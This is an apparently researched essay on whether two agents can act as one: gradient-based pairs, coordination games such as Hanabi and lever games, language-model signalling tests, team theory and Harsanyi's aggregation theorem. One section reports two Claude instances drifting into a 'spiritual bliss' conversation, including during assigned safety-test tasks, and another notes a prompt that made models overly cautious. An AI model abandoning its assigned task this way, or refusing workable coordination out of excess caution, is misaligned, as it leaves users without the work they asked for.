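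Suppose the two agents adjust a single number, with targets 0 and 10 and strengths 1 and 3. If the steps are tiny, *w* and *u* are almost the same number *x*. The first agent's turn changes *x* by −*ηx* and the second's by −3*η*(*x* − 10). The pair settles when these changes cancel, so *x* + 3(*x* − 10) = 0 and *x* = 7.5. In general, the pair settles at (*A* + *B*)⁻¹(*Aw*\* + *Bu*\*), an average of the targets weighted by the strengths. This point also minimises a weighted sum of the agents' squared errors, ½*A*(*x* − *w*\*)² + ½*B*(*x* − *u*\*)², because the slope of that function is zero where the two changes cancel.

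With a step size *η* of 0.1, the first agent multiplies the estimate by 0.9, giving *w*, and the second turns *w* into *u* = 0.7*w* + 3. Each round removes 37% of the distance to the resting state, in which *w* is about 7.30 and *u* about 8.11. The joint state is then fixed, but the shared estimate keeps alternating between these two values. Someone who saw the estimate only after the second agent's turns, and assumed tiny steps, would conclude that the second agent is 4.3 times as strong as the first, when it is actually 3 times as strong. Cosentino and colleagues prove that the pair reaches a unique resting state from any start if both agents have some strength in every direction and *η* times either agent's greatest strength is below 2.

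When the steps are small, the pair settles at the minimum of the weighted sum, but single turns don't always lower that sum. When the estimate is below 7.5, the first agent still pulls it towards 0, which lowers that agent's own loss and raises the weighted sum. Every move lowers the sum only if a whole round counts as one move. The weighted sum also predicts the effect of a new goal. If the first agent's target moves from 0 to 4, the minimum moves to 8.5 and the pair settles there. An observer can calculate the weights from the prompts before the exchange starts, so the joint objective isn't chosen afterwards to fit the outcome.

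When the agents' strengths differ by direction, they settle closer to each agent's target in the direction where that agent is stronger. Suppose the estimate has two coordinates, the first agent wants both to be 0, and the second wants both to be 10. The first agent's strengths are 9 and 1, and the second's are 1 and 9. They settle at 1 and 9, where each agent's loss is 45, compared with 125 at the midpoint, 5 and 5. But Cosentino and colleagues measure an agent's error as its plain distance from its target, and by that measure both agents do worse than at the midpoint, with an error of 9.1 instead of 7.1.

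Trained networks behaved as the formula predicts. With targets about 6 degrees apart, both errors fell close to zero. Both levelled off well above zero at about 90 degrees and at about 174 degrees, where the targets are almost opposite. This makes sense because, for targets of equal length, the gap at 6 degrees is only 7% of the gap at 90 degrees, while the gap at 174 degrees is just 1.4 times the gap at 90. In 1,000 further exchanges, the errors tended to rise with the angle. The angle doesn't fully measure disagreement, though, because two targets in the same direction can still be far apart if one is longer. If each agent is equally strong in all directions, the two end with identical errors only when they are also as strong as each other, a condition missing from Cosentino and colleagues' remark on this case. Strengths of 1 and 3 gave errors of 7.5 and 2.5.

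The second agent can reach its target exactly while the first stays biased. This happens if the second agent's turn completely removes what the first agent's pull adds, and the first agent could not close the gap between the targets in one turn. With Δ for that gap and *I* for the identity matrix, the condition is (*I* − *ηB*)*A*Δ = 0 and (*I* − *ηA*)Δ ≠ 0. In the example, a step size of 1/3 meets this condition because the second agent then moves the estimate straight to 10 on every turn. On each cycle, the first agent pulls the estimate back to 6.67 and the second returns it to 10. If the condition holds only approximately, the second agent's remaining error is at most proportional to how far the condition is from holding exactly.

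Cosentino and colleagues obtained this one-sided result with their trained networks and with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. GPT-5-mini received the exact data and the gradient formula, and only had to return the numbers. These runs show that it can carry out the update on request, but not that language models with different goals update this way in conversation.

The result changes if the second agent gives up its fixed target and becomes a helper that picks a new temporary target each turn. Suppose it sees the first agent move the estimate from 8 to 7.2. It knows that this agent's step times strength is 0.1, so it infers that the estimate started 8 away from the first agent's target, which must be 0. The helper then sets its own temporary target to −16.8, so that its ordinary update moves the estimate exactly to 0. The first agent alone would have needed 22 turns to reduce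 its error tenfold. Cosentino and colleagues emphasise that the helper does not need to know the first agent's target in advance. It does need to know that agent's strengths, from which it can work out the target after seeing one move.

Cosentino and colleagues present this as a case study of two simple optimisers and don't claim that it explains how language models collaborate on open-ended tasks. Squared losses make every update linear, so if the pair settles, it can only settle at one point, whatever its history. The model therefore has no equivalent of Ann and Bob's choice between the opera and the football. The joint objective is also easy to obtain here because both agents act on the same estimate.

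### When each agent controls its own variable

Suppose one agent controls *x* and the other controls *y*, and each takes small steps down its own loss. The first agent's loss is *x*²/2 + *bxy* and the second's is *y*²/2 + *cxy*. The first agent follows the slope *x* + *by*, and the second follows *y* + *cx*. Both slopes are zero at (0, 0), so it is a fixed point for any *b* and *c*.

If *b* = *c*, both slopes are slopes of a single function, the exact potential *P* = *x*²/2 + *y*²/2 + *bxy*. Because the agents are minimising losses, they move down *P* rather than up. When *b* is between −1 and 1, *P* is a bowl and the pair settles at the bottom. When *b* is 2, *P* is a saddle. Along the line *y* = −*x* it equals −*x*², which falls without limit, so the pair moves off in that direction for ever. The path claim is still true at every step, but the outcome claim cannot be true because *P* has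 no minimum.

Real quantities have limits, so suppose *x* and *y* must both stay between −1 and 1. When *b* is 0.99, the pair still goes to the centre from any starting point. When *b* is 1.01, the centre is no longer an attractor, and the starting points divide into two basins. The pair ends at (1, −1) if *x* was larger at the start and at (−1, 1) if *y* was.

Now let *c* = −*b*, for example *b* = 2 and *c* = −2. No function can fall every time either agent lowers its own loss, because restricting each variable to 1 or −1 turns the game into matching pennies, where self-interested moves go round in a loop. But under small steps, (*x*² + *y*²)/2 changes at the rate −*x*(*x* + *by*) − *y*(*y* − *bx*). The terms with *b* cancel and leave −(*x*² + *y*²), so the pair still spirals in to (0, 0).

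The function *x*² + *y*² keeps falling as the pair moves inward, but it is not a joint objective because the agents don't act to minimise it. If somebody holds *y* at 1, the first agent moves to *x* = −2, which raises *x*² + *y*² to 5, whereas a minimiser of that function would choose *x* = 0. A true common function is lowest where the agent chooses to move. With *b* and *c* both at 0.5 and *y* held at 1, the first agent moves to −0.5, where *P* is lowest.

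| *b* | *c* | Is there a common function? | Where small steps lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | To (0, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Away without limit |
| 2 | −2 | No | In a spiral to (0, 0) |

The remaining combination is the zero-sum game with losses *xy* and −*xy*, where the agents have no joint objective and never settle. A joint objective is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two agents to settle.

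Stability also depends on the update rule. With *b* = 2 and *c* = −2, the pair spirals outwards if both agents update simultaneously with a step size above 0.4. It also diverges if the agents take turns jumping to their best responses. Starting from *y* = 1, the first agent picks −2, the second −4, the first 8 and the second 16.

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a stable point can also be worse for both agents than another point. When *b* and *c* are both 0.8, the pair settles at (0, 0), where each agent's loss is 0, although each would have a lower loss of −0.3 at (1, −1).

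*Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises a way of separating these properties that Balduzzi and co-authors introduced in 2018. The method starts from the game's Jacobian, a matrix showing how each agent's slope responds to each variable. In the example, its rows are (1, *b*) and (*c*, 1). Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. Off the diagonal, the symmetric part here has (*b* + *c*)/2 in both places, and the antisymmetric part has (*b* − *c*)/2 in one and its negative in the other. The slopes fit a single function only if the antisymmetric part is zero, which requires *b* = *c*. Small enough steps are certain to settle if *b* + *c* is between −2 and 2, however strong the rotation from the antisymmetric part. Units matter again here. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the antisymmetric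 part is not zero, but multiplying the second agent's loss by four makes it zero.

Balduzzi and co-authors used this split to design symplectic gradient adjustment, an update that adds a correction built from the antisymmetric part. When *c* = −*b*, a correction of full weight cancels the rotation. The slopes become (1 + *b*²)*x* and (1 + *b*²)*y*, so the pair moves straight towards (0, 0). The adjusted agents have a common function, although the original ones had none. When *b* = *c*, the correction is zero, so a pair with *b* = 2 still diverges.

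### Steering a pair towards the best total

Li and colleagues wanted pairs to settle at an outcome that is good for the group. Their method, altruistic gradient adjustment, makes the agents follow

*g* + *λ*(*s* + *Hg*),

where *g* is the gradient of the collective loss (usually the sum of the agents' losses), *s* contains each agent's own gradient, and *H* describes the curvature of the collective loss. Steps down *Hg* make *g* smaller, so they lead to places where the collective loss is flat. A loss is flat at the top of a hill as well as at the bottom of a valley, so the method switches the sign of *λ* as needed. Li and colleagues prove that, with the right sign, the adjustment turns the pair towards stable points of the collective objective and away from unstable ones nearby.

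In the Prisoner's Dilemma with degrees of cooperation, selfish agents choose 0 and the best total is at 1/2. Without the curvature term, the rule in effect gives each agent a concern of 1/(1 + *λ*) for the other. The pair then settles at 1/(2 + *λ*), which is 0.33 when *λ* is 1 and less than 0.01 when *λ* is 100. With the curvature term, the pair settles at 0.455 and 0.445 for the same two values of *λ*. The sign rule removes the remaining gap by making *λ* negative just below 1/2 and positive above it, so the pair hovers around 1/2. Just below 1/2, the agents move against their own gradients. Their individual interests affect how they reach the settling point more than where it is, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main focus is on stable points of the collective objective.

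Li and colleagues tested altruistic gradient adjustment in a game where two players each have a budget of 1, and the host multiplies whatever they contribute by 1.5 and splits it equally. The total payoff is 2 if nobody contributes and 3 if both contribute everything. After at most 100 steps, averaged over 50 random runs, agents that followed their own gradients reached 2.32, and symplectic gradient adjustment reached 2.31. Following the collective gradient alone gave 2.81, and altruistic gradient adjustment gave 2.90. Li and colleagues call their method the fairest because the two players got 1.44 and 1.46. The collective gradient gave them 1.43 and 1.38, but each figure has an error margin of about 0.06, so the difference could be chance. Their method also beat the alternatives they tried in games with five and ten agents. Every agent has to follow a gradient that includes the others' losses,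 so the method suits a designer who trains the whole group.

### Regimes in learning programs and human pairs

Rudd-Jones and colleagues looked for regimes in programs that use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns from experience to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Each program learns independently, and the joint state consists of all the programs' parameters. Random exploration and noisy updates keep the joint state from ever fully settling, so they measured where it spends its time. *Spread* is the size of its fluctuations. *Divergence* is positive if two runs with nearly identical starts drift apart, which is a sign of chaos. *Dimension* is near 0 for a point and near 1 for a loop. The table gives averages over eight runs.

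| Game | Spread | Divergence | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Chicken (two drivers, each wants the other to swerve) | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Stag Hunt (a joint hunt pays best but fails alone) | 0.55 | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Simple Spread (three agents cover three landmarks) | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching pennies | 2.35 | 0.04 | 1.15 |

Matching pennies, where the goals are opposed, stands out for cycling. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs mostly settled near mutual defection, although one method of exploration led them to either of two fixed points. The finer classifications are less certain. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the same dimension, 0.44, as a fixed point in the Prisoner's Dilemma and as a noisy cycle in Simple Spread. They also treat the positive divergence in matching pennies as cycling, although their own definition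 makes it evidence of chaos.

Changing the learning program's settings changed the regime even when the payoffs stayed the same, so the regime could not be predicted from the programs' goals alone. In matching pennies, programs that eventually stopped exploring converged to a fixed point. A small amount of lasting exploration produced a cycle, and a large amount blurred the cycle until, with some settings, it was almost pure noise. The researchers note that their estimates come from limited samples and that they don't yet have a theory linking a program's design to the attractors it will produce.

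Human pairs sometimes cycle too. De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues, in *Computational joint action* (2024), studied pairs of people who each held the handle of a small robot, with a virtual spring connecting the two handles. Both players had to move from the same start to the same end, 10 cm away, but each also had to pass through a point that the other couldn't see. Both were told to keep the spring force low. The best solution is for both to take the same path through both points, in either order.

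In the first experiment, one order was shorter than the other. All 15 pairs developed movements consistent with the shorter order, although neither player knew the other's goal. Pairs came closest to it when they could see their partner's position on a screen. Pairs with less information tended to take turns, with each player leading towards their own point and following towards their partner's.

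In the second experiment, the two orders were equally good, and the results for 18 new pairs were much more mixed. Some pairs settled on an order. In others, both players kept switching order at the same time, as Ann and Bob do when they revise their plans simultaneously. In the remaining pairs, the players ignored each other and put up with the extra force. By the end, only 16 of the 36 players were regularly passing close to their partner's point. An on-screen arrow showing the force made no significant difference, as 9 of the 18 players with the arrow did so, compared with 7 of the 18 without it.

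De Vicariis and colleagues fitted a model in which each player predicts their partner's next movement and responds as well as possible to that prediction. The fit suggests that successful players gave more weight to what their partner had just done and less to their own earlier beliefs. The model was worse at reproducing players who ignored their partner, so it better explains how pairs coordinate than why some never do. The contrast between the experiments is easier to interpret, because the goals overlapped in the same way in both, but the second lacked a difference in cost that favoured one of the two orders.

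### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a recurring end state in conversations between two instances of its language model Claude Opus 4. The finding appeared in the model's system card, a document that describes its tests and behaviour. Researchers gave the instances minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the two soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or empty messages to represent silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 sampled conversations, 96 times on average. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that nobody had trained the model to produce it.

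Conversations seem to reach this state from a wide range of starting points. Even in automated safety tests where the model had a specific task or role, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. Luisa Rodriguez, in her summary of a podcast interview with Anthropic's Kyle Fish, adds that some conversations reached it from an adversarial start. But nobody defined a joint state or pushed a conversation away from its end state to see whether it would return, so "attractor" is only a description here.

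Jake Eaton, interviewing Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, describes the pattern as a kind of feedback loop, which could explain it without either instance aiming for the end state. Suppose each reply is 10% more effusive than the one before. The conversation is then about twice as effusive after 7 turns and 17 times as effusive after 30. This fits Anthropic's observation that instances with the option to end the conversation did so after about 7 turns, usually before anything spiritual came up. If both had been trying to reach the end state, they would probably have kept going. Both were copies of the same model, so the result is weak evidence about separately built agents with different goals.

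## Is a fully shared goal enough to make two agents act as one?

When two agents' goals overlap completely, both get the same payoff in every outcome, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and the shared payoff is itself an exact potential. Even so, the pair often does much worse than a single agent that controlled both of their actions, either because neither agent knows which of several good plans the other is following or because the two see different things.

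### Ten levers and a stranger

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simple game to isolate the problem of choosing between plans. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but the players get nothing unless they both pick the same lever.

A single agent controlling both players would have them pull the same lever, choosing any of the nine that pay 1. Two strangers can't do this reliably, because those nine levers look alike and the players have no way to agree on one. If each picks one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and expect about 0.11. The remaining lever is the only one that both can single out, and they get 0.9 if both choose it.

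To prefer the 0.9 lever, a player needs only a little confidence that its partner will pull it. Suppose the partner pulls it with probability *r* and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. The expected reward is 0.9*r* for pulling the 0.9 lever and (1 − *r*)/9 for pulling any other, so the 0.9 lever is better when *r* exceeds about 0.11.

Strangers therefore do best by settling on the least valuable of the ten possible matches. The outcome claim is false for their shared payoff, even though that payoff is all either of them wants. Even players who ask what "we" should do, rather than what each should do alone, cannot tell the nine levers apart.

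Programs that learn games usually train by self-play, in which one learning process controls both players and improves them together. In the lever game, each training run settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, but different runs may settle on different levers. The *self-play score* is what an agent earns with the partner it trained with, which here is 1. To get the *cross-play score*, researchers train two pairs separately, swap the partners and average the payoffs of the two mixed pairs, which here gives about 0.11. A large gap between the two scores means the agents depend on conventions that separately trained partners don't share.

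Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, trains each agent with a partner that sees the game under shuffled labels. It maximises the average of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)), where *J* is the expected payoff of two strategies and *φ* ranges over all relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, these relabellings can permute the nine equal levers but not the tenth. With a shuffled partner, "pull lever 3" therefore has an expected payoff of 1/9, while "pull the 0.9 lever" has an expected payoff of 0.9.

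Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, assuming that the labels mean nothing to the agents. But both designers must choose Other-Play and recognise the same relabellings, so they still need a convention, though one convention about how to train agents can replace many about particular games.

### From levers to card games

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading learning method for Hanabi, and trained 12 agents with each of four variants. The extra task in the table is to predict whether a card is playable.

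| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about 24 with familiar partners, so their self-play scores don't predict their cross-play scores. One agent trained with plain SAD used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

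The extra task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards. Shuffling the colours also leaves some private conventions intact. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. When different people played the same deck with each bot, the Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Other-Play no longer held the best score with unfamiliar partners by 2022, according to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022).

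Another common test is Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Hu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Carroll and co-authors, which used the game, for the finding that self-play agents tend to develop "inhuman" strategies. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the game to more than two players, some of them unfamiliar to the rest. Agents trained to work with unfamiliar partners were better than self-play agents at coordinating with their own team and the newcomers at the same time.

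These cross-play tests usually pair agents from repeated runs of one program, whereas real designers would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, therefore built 22 versions of an Other-Play program with different network designs and settings, and trained each version eight times to play the cooperative game Yokai. They discarded 11 versions that played badly even with familiar partners. Agents from the remaining 11 scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. So designers who agree on Other-Play may not need to agree on the details. But the same researchers wrote every version, and they tested only one game and one underlying learning algorithm.

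### Language models with no agreed signal

People often coordinate through labels. Hu and colleagues cite the puzzle of where to meet a friend you have lost in New York, which people solve by thinking of places both would find obvious. Other-Play ignores labels, but language models read a description of the game in words and could use its labels to coordinate as people do.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can coordinate with strangers in a game called Cat & Dog. One player sees a cat or a dog, and the other has to name the animal. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The player who sees the animal can turn a lamp on or leave it off for free, or give up 5 to remove the wall between the players. Either player can also quit for a payoff of 1 or less.

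If the players had agreed that the lamp means "cat", they could earn 10 every time. Strangers have no such agreement, so a guess based on the lamp is right half the time and earns nothing on average. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5.

The models were told in their prompts that they would play with independently developed partners, but most mixed pairs scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro turned the lamp on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took a lit lamp to mean a dog. Each described its own reading as the usual or natural one, though Gemini had noted in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either. Several other models turned the lamp on no matter which animal they saw, which gave their partner no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed the wall.

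Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable idea of the natural signal should then be able to use it, but most could not. The share of cases in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. In the rest it turned the lamp on for both animals. Two agents can therefore have the same goal and the same design, know that they do, and still fail to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues cite a similar case, a 2024 video of two Waymo self-driving cars failing to coordinate with each other.

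Newer models do not reliably solve this. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

Labels can also suggest competing plans. Some of the models wrote programs that could play either role, and these programs often relied on alphabetical order. Many matched "cat" with "lamp on", while others read off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "lamp off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). In a version of the lever game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others, at 1.01, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if both models had chosen it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff.

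Hayler and colleagues propose that independent developers agree to add a short text to their agents' prompts, instructing them to avoid any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention. With this text, models consistently removed the wall. It reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2, but helped much less when models wrote programs. It also made models too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention during play. Like Other-Play, it requires developers to agree before the agents meet.

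Results from Hanabi are more encouraging. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-minis scored in between, and did not collapse as Hu and colleagues' self-play agents did. The evidence is preliminary and covers one combination of models. One possible explanation is that these models have few private conventions to lose, since even with copies of themselves they score far below the 24 points of specialised agents.

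### How learning together can fail

Agents that train together can develop a convention of their own, but they may also learn the wrong thing. In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura study Q-learners that have the same best outcome but may rank other outcomes differently. Each learner estimates the payoffs of its own actions from experience. Fulda and Ventura identify three causes of failure. The following examples are our own, and both agents receive the payoff in each cell.

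**Poor individual learning** happens when an agent fails to find its best response to the other.

| | Second agent: left | Second agent: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: up** | 10 | 5 |
| **First agent: down** | 6 | 0 |

Suppose one agent chooses up or down, the other chooses left or right, and both receive the same reward. Up is always better than down, and left is always better than right, so up and left together give the highest reward, 10. If the agents first try up and right, for a reward of 5, then down and left, for a reward of 6, and stop exploring there, the first agent will rate down above up. They will stay at 6 and never discover the 10. The first agent compared its actions while its partner was also changing, so it credited its own switch to down with an improvement that came from its partner's switch to left.

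**Action shadowing** happens when a good action looks bad because of what the partner does while exploring.

| | Second agent: left | Second agent: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: risky** | 10 | −20 |
| **First agent: safe** | 2 | 2 |

If the second agent explores by choosing left half the time, the risky action averages −5 and the safe one averages 2, so the first agent chooses the safe action. The second agent correctly learns to go left, but the pair gets only 2. The agents could avoid this by watching each other's actions and keeping a separate estimate for each pair of actions, instead of one for each of their own actions. In games without randomness, they could also remember only the highest payoff from each action.

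**An equilibrium selection problem** arises when more than one outcome is best for both agents.

| | Second agent: left | Second agent: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: left** | 10 | 0 |
| **First agent: right** | 0 | 10 |

Both agents can know the whole table and still miss each other, as the strangers at the levers do.

Fulda and Ventura prove that two agents with none of these problems reach an outcome that is best for both. Without poor learning or shadowing, each agent chooses an action that is part of an outcome that is best for it. Because the two agents have the same best outcomes, this outcome is also best for the other agent. If there is only one such outcome, both agents choose their part of it, and their actions together produce it.

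They also designed a learning rule for cases with several best outcomes. Each agent observes the other's actions and becomes more likely to repeat an action that has just earned the highest payoff it knows of, so an accidental match can grow into a convention. In tests with five actions per agent and five equally good matches, pairs that had learned the payoffs beforehand consistently settled on one match. Pairs that learned the payoffs and the convention at the same time did better when they changed their behaviour slowly. The convention is specific to the pair that formed it, and a new partner might have settled on any of the other four matches.

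### When two agents see different things

Agents with the same goal and an agreed plan can still do worse than a single agent because each has only part of the information. Team theory studies groups whose members share a goal but know different things. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) traces the field to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's work on one-off decisions in organisations and to Hans Witsenhausen's work on systems that change over time. It characterises each problem by its *information structure*, meaning who knows what about the system, and when. A single controller that remembers everything it has seen and done is a special case.

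A simplified version of one of Mahajan and Mannan's examples shows how splitting information between agents can make them perform worse. Two devices share a radio channel, and each has a message to send with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A transmission succeeds only if exactly one device sends, and the pair scores 1 for each success. A controller that had both devices' information would succeed whenever at least one had a message, which happens with probability 3/4.

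Each device sees only its own messages. If both send whenever they can, they succeed when exactly one of them has a message, which is half the time. If only the first device ever sends, they also succeed half the time. More generally, if the devices send an available message with probabilities *a* and *b*, they succeed with probability (*a* + *b* − *ab*)/2, which never exceeds 1/2. They lose a quarter of all opportunities even though their goals don't conflict and neither makes a mistake.

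### Rewriting a pair as one planner

Such a pair can still be equivalent to a single planner, as Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) show in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information all members share. The coordinator cannot tell a device whether to send, because it doesn't know whether the device has a message. But it can give each device a rule, which they call a prescription, that maps the device's private observations to actions, such as "send if you have a message".

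The coordinator can do exactly as well as the best pair of separate strategies, because choosing prescriptions is equivalent to choosing strategies. A member's strategy maps its private information and the common information to an action. For any fixed common information, the strategy is a rule from private information to action, which is a prescription. Conversely, a list with one prescription for every possible state of the common information is a complete strategy.

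This translation can also greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose each of two members sees one common yes-or-no signal and one private yes-or-no signal, and then makes a yes-or-no choice. Each member can face four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, and the pair has 16 × 16 = 256. For a given value of the common signal, each member has only four possible prescriptions, so the coordinator compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Doing this for both values takes 32 comparisons instead of 256.

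When the problem lasts for several steps, the coordinator uses the common history to track how likely each possible state is, including what each member privately knows. Suppose both devices send, and each can see afterwards that the other did. Nothing got through, so each knows that the other still has a message. The coordinator can then tell the first device to send and the second to wait, and the next transmission is certain to succeed.

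Nobody has to build this coordinator, because each member can work out the coordinator's instructions alone from common information. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) calls it a "virtual coordinator". In this precise sense, two agents can act as one optimiser, which chooses both members' rules but knows less than the members do together. For one isolated transmission, the best it can achieve with the two devices is 1/2. Someone who compared the devices with a controller that sees everything would find that they do worse, and might wrongly conclude that they were not pursuing a single aim.

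The method assumes that the members have agreed beforehand on what they will share and remember, and that each knows the rules the other follows. They need to know these rules to interpret each other's behaviour. For example, if the first device follows the rule "send if you have a message" and stays silent, the second learns that the first has nothing to send. But if the first follows the rule "wait", the second learns nothing from its silence, because it would be silent with or without a message.

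Independently designed agents lack this shared knowledge. Suppose two designers each work out the coordinator's best plan correctly. After a collision, the first device can send while the second waits, or the reverse, and both options are equally good. If the designers pick different options, both devices may send again or both may wait. The problem of split information then becomes another lever game, with two levers.

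The agents also can't rely on improving their rules one at a time. Nayyar and colleagues note that agents who do this may stop short of the best joint plan.

### When one controller can become two

*Two Agents Acting as One* (Harder, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) measures how closely two agents have to coordinate to reach a shared goal. It uses the mutual information between their actions, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's, in bits. If two people always go the same way, left half the time and right half the time, their coordination is 1 bit.

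The two people may just be following the same traffic light. Harder and colleagues therefore also define *intrinsic coordination*, the mutual information that remains once we know the state of the environment. If the light fully determines where both people go, their intrinsic coordination is zero, and two separate controllers that each watch the light can replace a central one. If intrinsic coordination is above zero, the central controller does something that two independent controllers could not reproduce.

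In simulations by Harder and colleagues, two agents moved around a small grid and had to occupy two adjacent cells in the centre as quickly as possible. Either agent could take either cell, but they blocked each other if they tried to enter the same one. The researchers compared a shared controller with two separate controllers, and varied how much information about the agents' positions the controllers could use.

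When the controllers had enough information to play optimally, the shared controller had almost no intrinsic coordination, and two separate controllers did equally well. This is to be expected, because when a controller sees the whole state of a finite problem like this one, at least one optimal plan assigns each agent a definite action in every state. Each agent can then follow its own half of the plan.

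With less information, the shared controller did better than separate controllers. On a strip six cells long and one cell wide, with very little information, it always moved the agents in opposite directions, either towards each other or apart. It needed no information about their positions to synchronise them. Separate controllers cannot do this, because their coordination is limited to the amount of information that the less informed one takes from the environment.

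The effect depended on how crowded the grid was. In a 4 × 5 grid, coordination under the shared controller was about 1.54 bits higher with very little information than with enough to play optimally. In a 6 × 7 grid, where the agents rarely got in each other's way, the difference was only about 0.05 bits.

Harder and colleagues describe two agents as "acting as one" when their shared controller cannot be split. By that definition, the agents acted as one when limited information made them play imperfectly, but not when they played best. Close coordination is therefore a poor guide to how well a pair pursues its goal. Splitting the controller without loss depended on favourable conditions, because each separate controller had access to the whole grid and used the other's current strategy to compute its own.

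## Can two agents agree to become a single agent?

The virtual coordinator of team theory picks rules for two members who want the same thing. If the members' goals differ, they must first settle what the coordinator should maximise. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under three conditions, it can only be a weighted sum of the members' own utilities:

- Each member maximises expected utility, so it values a gamble at the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
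- The pair does the same with a utility function of its own, and everyone agrees on the probabilities.
- The pair respects unanimity. If both members prefer one option to another, so does the pair, and if both are indifferent, the pair is too.

The pair's utility is then *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. By unanimity, the pair's utility can depend only on the members' two utilities. Suppose Ann and Bob toss a fair coin to decide whether to meet at the opera, worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, or at the football, worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob. The toss is worth 1.5 to each, and the pair must value it halfway between the two meetings. For this to hold for every possible gamble, the pair's utility must rise at a constant rate with each member's utility, and these rates are the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂.

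The theorem does not determine the weights, so the members still have to bargain over them. The units used for each member's payoffs are no longer a problem, because multiplying all of Ann's payoffs by ten makes no difference if the pair also divides her weight by ten.

### Sharing a cake

Suppose Ann's and Bob's utilities each equal the amount of cake they eat. The merged agent gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight, even if the difference is slight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so a tiny incentive could decide who does. An expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes, even if the toss seems fairer, because the value of the toss lies between the values of the outcomes.

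One reply is that the example seems bad only because people don't value cake this way. An agent with linear utility is as happy with a 50% chance of a whole cake as with half a cake for certain. Suppose a weekly budget buys 10 cakes for whichever agent is closer to the bakery or 5 for the other, and each agent is closer half the time. If they split the budget equally, each gets 5 cakes in the weeks when it is closer and 2.5 in the other weeks, an average of 3.75. A merged agent with equal weights spends the whole budget on whichever is closer, so each averages 5.

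If each extra slice matters less than the last, maximising a weighted sum produces ordinary compromises. For example, when each member's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights give each of them half the cake. Doubling Ann's weight relative to Bob's gives her 80%.

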